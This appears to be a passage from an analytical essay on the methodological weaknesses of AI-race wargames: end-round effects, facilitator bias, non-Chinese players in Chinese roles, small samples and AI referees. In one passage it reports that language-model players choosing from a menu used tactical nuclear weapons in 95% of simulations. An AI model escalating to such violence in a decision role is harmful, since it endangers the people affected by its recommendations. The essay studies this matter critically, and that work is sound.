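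Players have less reason to cooperate when they know which round is the last. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither side has a reason to cooperate in the final round, since nobody can punish it afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players of Contrary Sim know how many rounds there are, and players of Intelligence Rising can see how much of the afternoon is left.

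In Intelligence Rising, major attacks and broken agreements tended to come late. Players may have acted then because they knew the game was about to end, or because the leader was close to the most advanced AI, which would alarm a real government too. The published records cannot separate these two causes. Organisers could do so by ending some sessions at a random time, or by letting one team approach a breakthrough in the second turn with several turns still to play. RAND's Breakwater keeps the date of the breakthrough uncertain, so its results could help if RAND published them.

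### Moves the rules allow

A game without a chip score can include a war over Taiwan, but its players can't compete for chips separately from researchers or data. The 2021 game had no separate contest for chips.

Chips became more prominent in later games, and at some point the designers added a separate rule for compute. The rule may have encouraged players to think about chips, but a participant had asked for it, so at least some of the interest came before the rule.

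Some of the restraint in the games also comes from the organisers. RAND excluded war from its supply chain exercise, and CNAS wanted to see what China could achieve without going to war.

Most games also make it hard to do nothing. League and Dawson observe that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't have. A real Chinese government that disliked its options might watch and wait for two years, but a team in Intelligence Rising has to act on its turn, and a team that is behind has few harmless moves that would help it.

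How organisers present the options may also matter. The AI players in League and Dawson's crisis wrote their own moves. In other experiments, AI players chose from a menu, and a study by Kenneth Payne found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson can't tell whether the menu, the assigned goals or something else explains the difference. Contrary Sim's sample actions include a chip ban and a large investment in Chinese factories. Its organisers could remove these examples from the list for half of the groups and count how many of those groups still think of them.

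### Facilitators who design, run and report

In most of these exercises, the same people designed the game, ran it and described the results, so their beliefs can influence all three stages. A facilitator who expects a lagging power to attack may make cyber power a way to win, rule that an attack succeeds, and later remember that game better than one without an attack.

A single remark can change what a player considers. In the 2021 game, China's player considered a military strike only after Gruetzemacher told him that other countries would accept one.

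The designers of Intelligence Rising could estimate their influence on the results by comparing the games each of them ran. If lagging teams attacked much more often under one designer than under the others, with similar players, the facilitator would be a likely cause. Their study doesn't break down results by facilitator. The comparison would be crude, because the three share many assumptions and have written records for only some of the games.

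RAND's Day After exercises largely avoid this problem because all the groups receive the same news, whoever leads the discussion. But the script reflects its author's assumptions. If the author believes that China will launch a crash programme to achieve AGI, all six groups face a China that does so.

An AI referee applies its assumptions faster and to more games than a human referee does. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists opaque rulings and escalation caused by adjudication itself among the dangers of using language models in wargames. A model that both plays a country and rules on its moves decides what the country attempts and what happens as a result. In Contrary Sim, people make the moves, so the AI system controls only the result. Matlin argues that organisers should not use language-model wargames to inform policy without a safety case (a documented argument that others can audit),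 and that these games are better suited to testing the AI systems themselves.

Repeating an AI referee's rulings many times would not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. If a referee lets a smuggling plan succeed in 80 of 100 trials, organisers learn how that referee tends to rule, but they still don't know how well customs officers in Malaysia would catch smugglers. They would need to compare the rulings with something external, such as records of how much smuggling governments have detected, or the judgements of specialists who haven't seen the referee's answers.

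### Western players in Chinese roles

The people who played China may have mattered as much as the rules. Most players of Intelligence Rising came from Europe or North America. A student from London playing the head of Alphabet can draw on years of news and perhaps a few acquaintances in the industry, but may be less comfortable playing China's defence minister and more likely to fall back on a stereotype or simply play to win.

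The published accounts of the AI race games don't appear to identify any Chinese official among the players, or any specialist on Chinese politics who played China. Exercises on related subjects have come closer, with two CNAS experts playing China in the think tank's 2023 exercise for members of Congress and CSIS giving the role to an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine. Neither is the same as a Chinese participant. An American specialist knows what Chinese leaders have said and done, but may share US officials' assumptions about what those leaders would do in an unprecedented crisis.

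Many players were also already concerned about AI risk, which probably affected how teams playing China treated safety. But a group with this concern can still be unpredictable, as in the 2021 game, when China's player was ruthless.

The best data on how similar teams respond to a rival come from a crisis game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, although the game is not about chips. It ran from August 2023 to November 2024, with participants from government, the armed forces, industry and universities (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analyses the choices of 214 of these participants, in 48 teams.

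The Hoover Institution's *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, the briefing for players, describes a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats harass an American carrier group and fire on one of its helicopters. Every player has an American role, such as deputy secretary of state or commander of US forces in the region, and must advise the president on whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

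The organisers varied three facts at random. In the first move, they told some teams that the AI system was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the system caused Chinese casualties whatever the team had recommended, and the organisers varied whether China then tried to escalate the crisis or preserve the status quo.

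Of the three, only China's behaviour had a detectable effect on what human teams chose. Scriptwriters can therefore change players' decisions by changing how the rival behaves, which is directly relevant to RAND's Day After exercises. The lack of a detectable effect from accuracy and training is weaker evidence. If the organisers divided the 48 teams evenly, each comparison had only about 24 teams on each side and could easily have missed a modest difference.

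The teams also differed. Lamparth and colleagues found that teams that had acted aggressively in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had tried to calm the crisis. Some teams seem to have been more hawkish from the start, though teams may also have felt they should be consistent. In a game like Intelligence Rising, with one team per country, a single hawkish team can decide how the lagging side behaves.

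The researchers collected information about the players' expertise, age, gender and education, but the paper reports the effect of background only for players simulated by language models. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the researchers described a whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". This mainly shows that the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were poor at playing a part, not that background doesn't matter, since two real teams with those descriptions would presumably behave very differently.

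Organisers could test whether playing China, rather than simply being behind, changes what players do by reversing the starting position. One group would play China from behind, and a similar group would play the United States from behind with the same scores. If both groups attacked the leader equally often, being behind would explain the attacks better than the players' ideas about China. Cyber Surprise provides only weak evidence on this, because the United States was behind in just one use of AI.

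### Few runs and no controls

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that most wargames described as analytic fall short of scientific standards. In the games they reviewed, organisers had usually not tested their results for statistical significance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control sessions. They recognise that money and players' time are the main obstacles.

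Testing whether one rule changes the outcome would take many games. Suppose that counting chips separately raises the share of games in which China moves against Taiwan from 20% to 50%. By a rough calculation, organisers would need about 39 games with the chip count and 39 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising needed almost four years to run 43 games, and they weren't holding everything else constant.

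The Hoover Institution could study 48 teams partly because each one played against a scripted China. If the teams had played one another, there would have been only 24 games, and each would have taken a different course after the first move. Organisers who want many comparable runs therefore have good reason to script China, but they then can't see what players in China's position would do.

The same caution applies to numbers from small sets of games. Seven of the 12 Taiwan games produced a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, but the games were not a random sample of possible crises, and the report warns that the probability of nuclear use "cannot be inferred from these results". Even in a random sample, seven out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 85%.

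Defenders of wargames reply that most of them shouldn't be judged on how well they estimate probabilities. RAND and the designers of Intelligence Rising mainly want to prepare people for choices they may face, and League and Dawson also accept that teaching and exploratory games are useful. A single session can reveal an option or a misunderstanding. In the 2021 game, the American team discovered that its agreement with China didn't bind companies that no player represented. A treaty negotiator could learn from that mistake without knowing how often it would happen.

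Human players can also add something that a formal model leaves out. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces RAND's first political-military simulation to a dispute in the early 1950s between its mathematicians and its social scientists over how to study nuclear weapons. According to Lamparth and colleagues, citing this history, early attempts to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons. A player's hesitation to order a strike that the points table favours is useful evidence, even from only one session.

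This defence applies to discovering what could happen, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising also make claims about frequency, such as how often runners-up attack. Their growing worry about such attacks, which Axios also reported, may be justified. But they drew it from games in which they wrote the rules that gave second place no value and ruled on the attacks themselves. Organisers using different rules would need to find the same pattern before anyone could treat it as a forecast.
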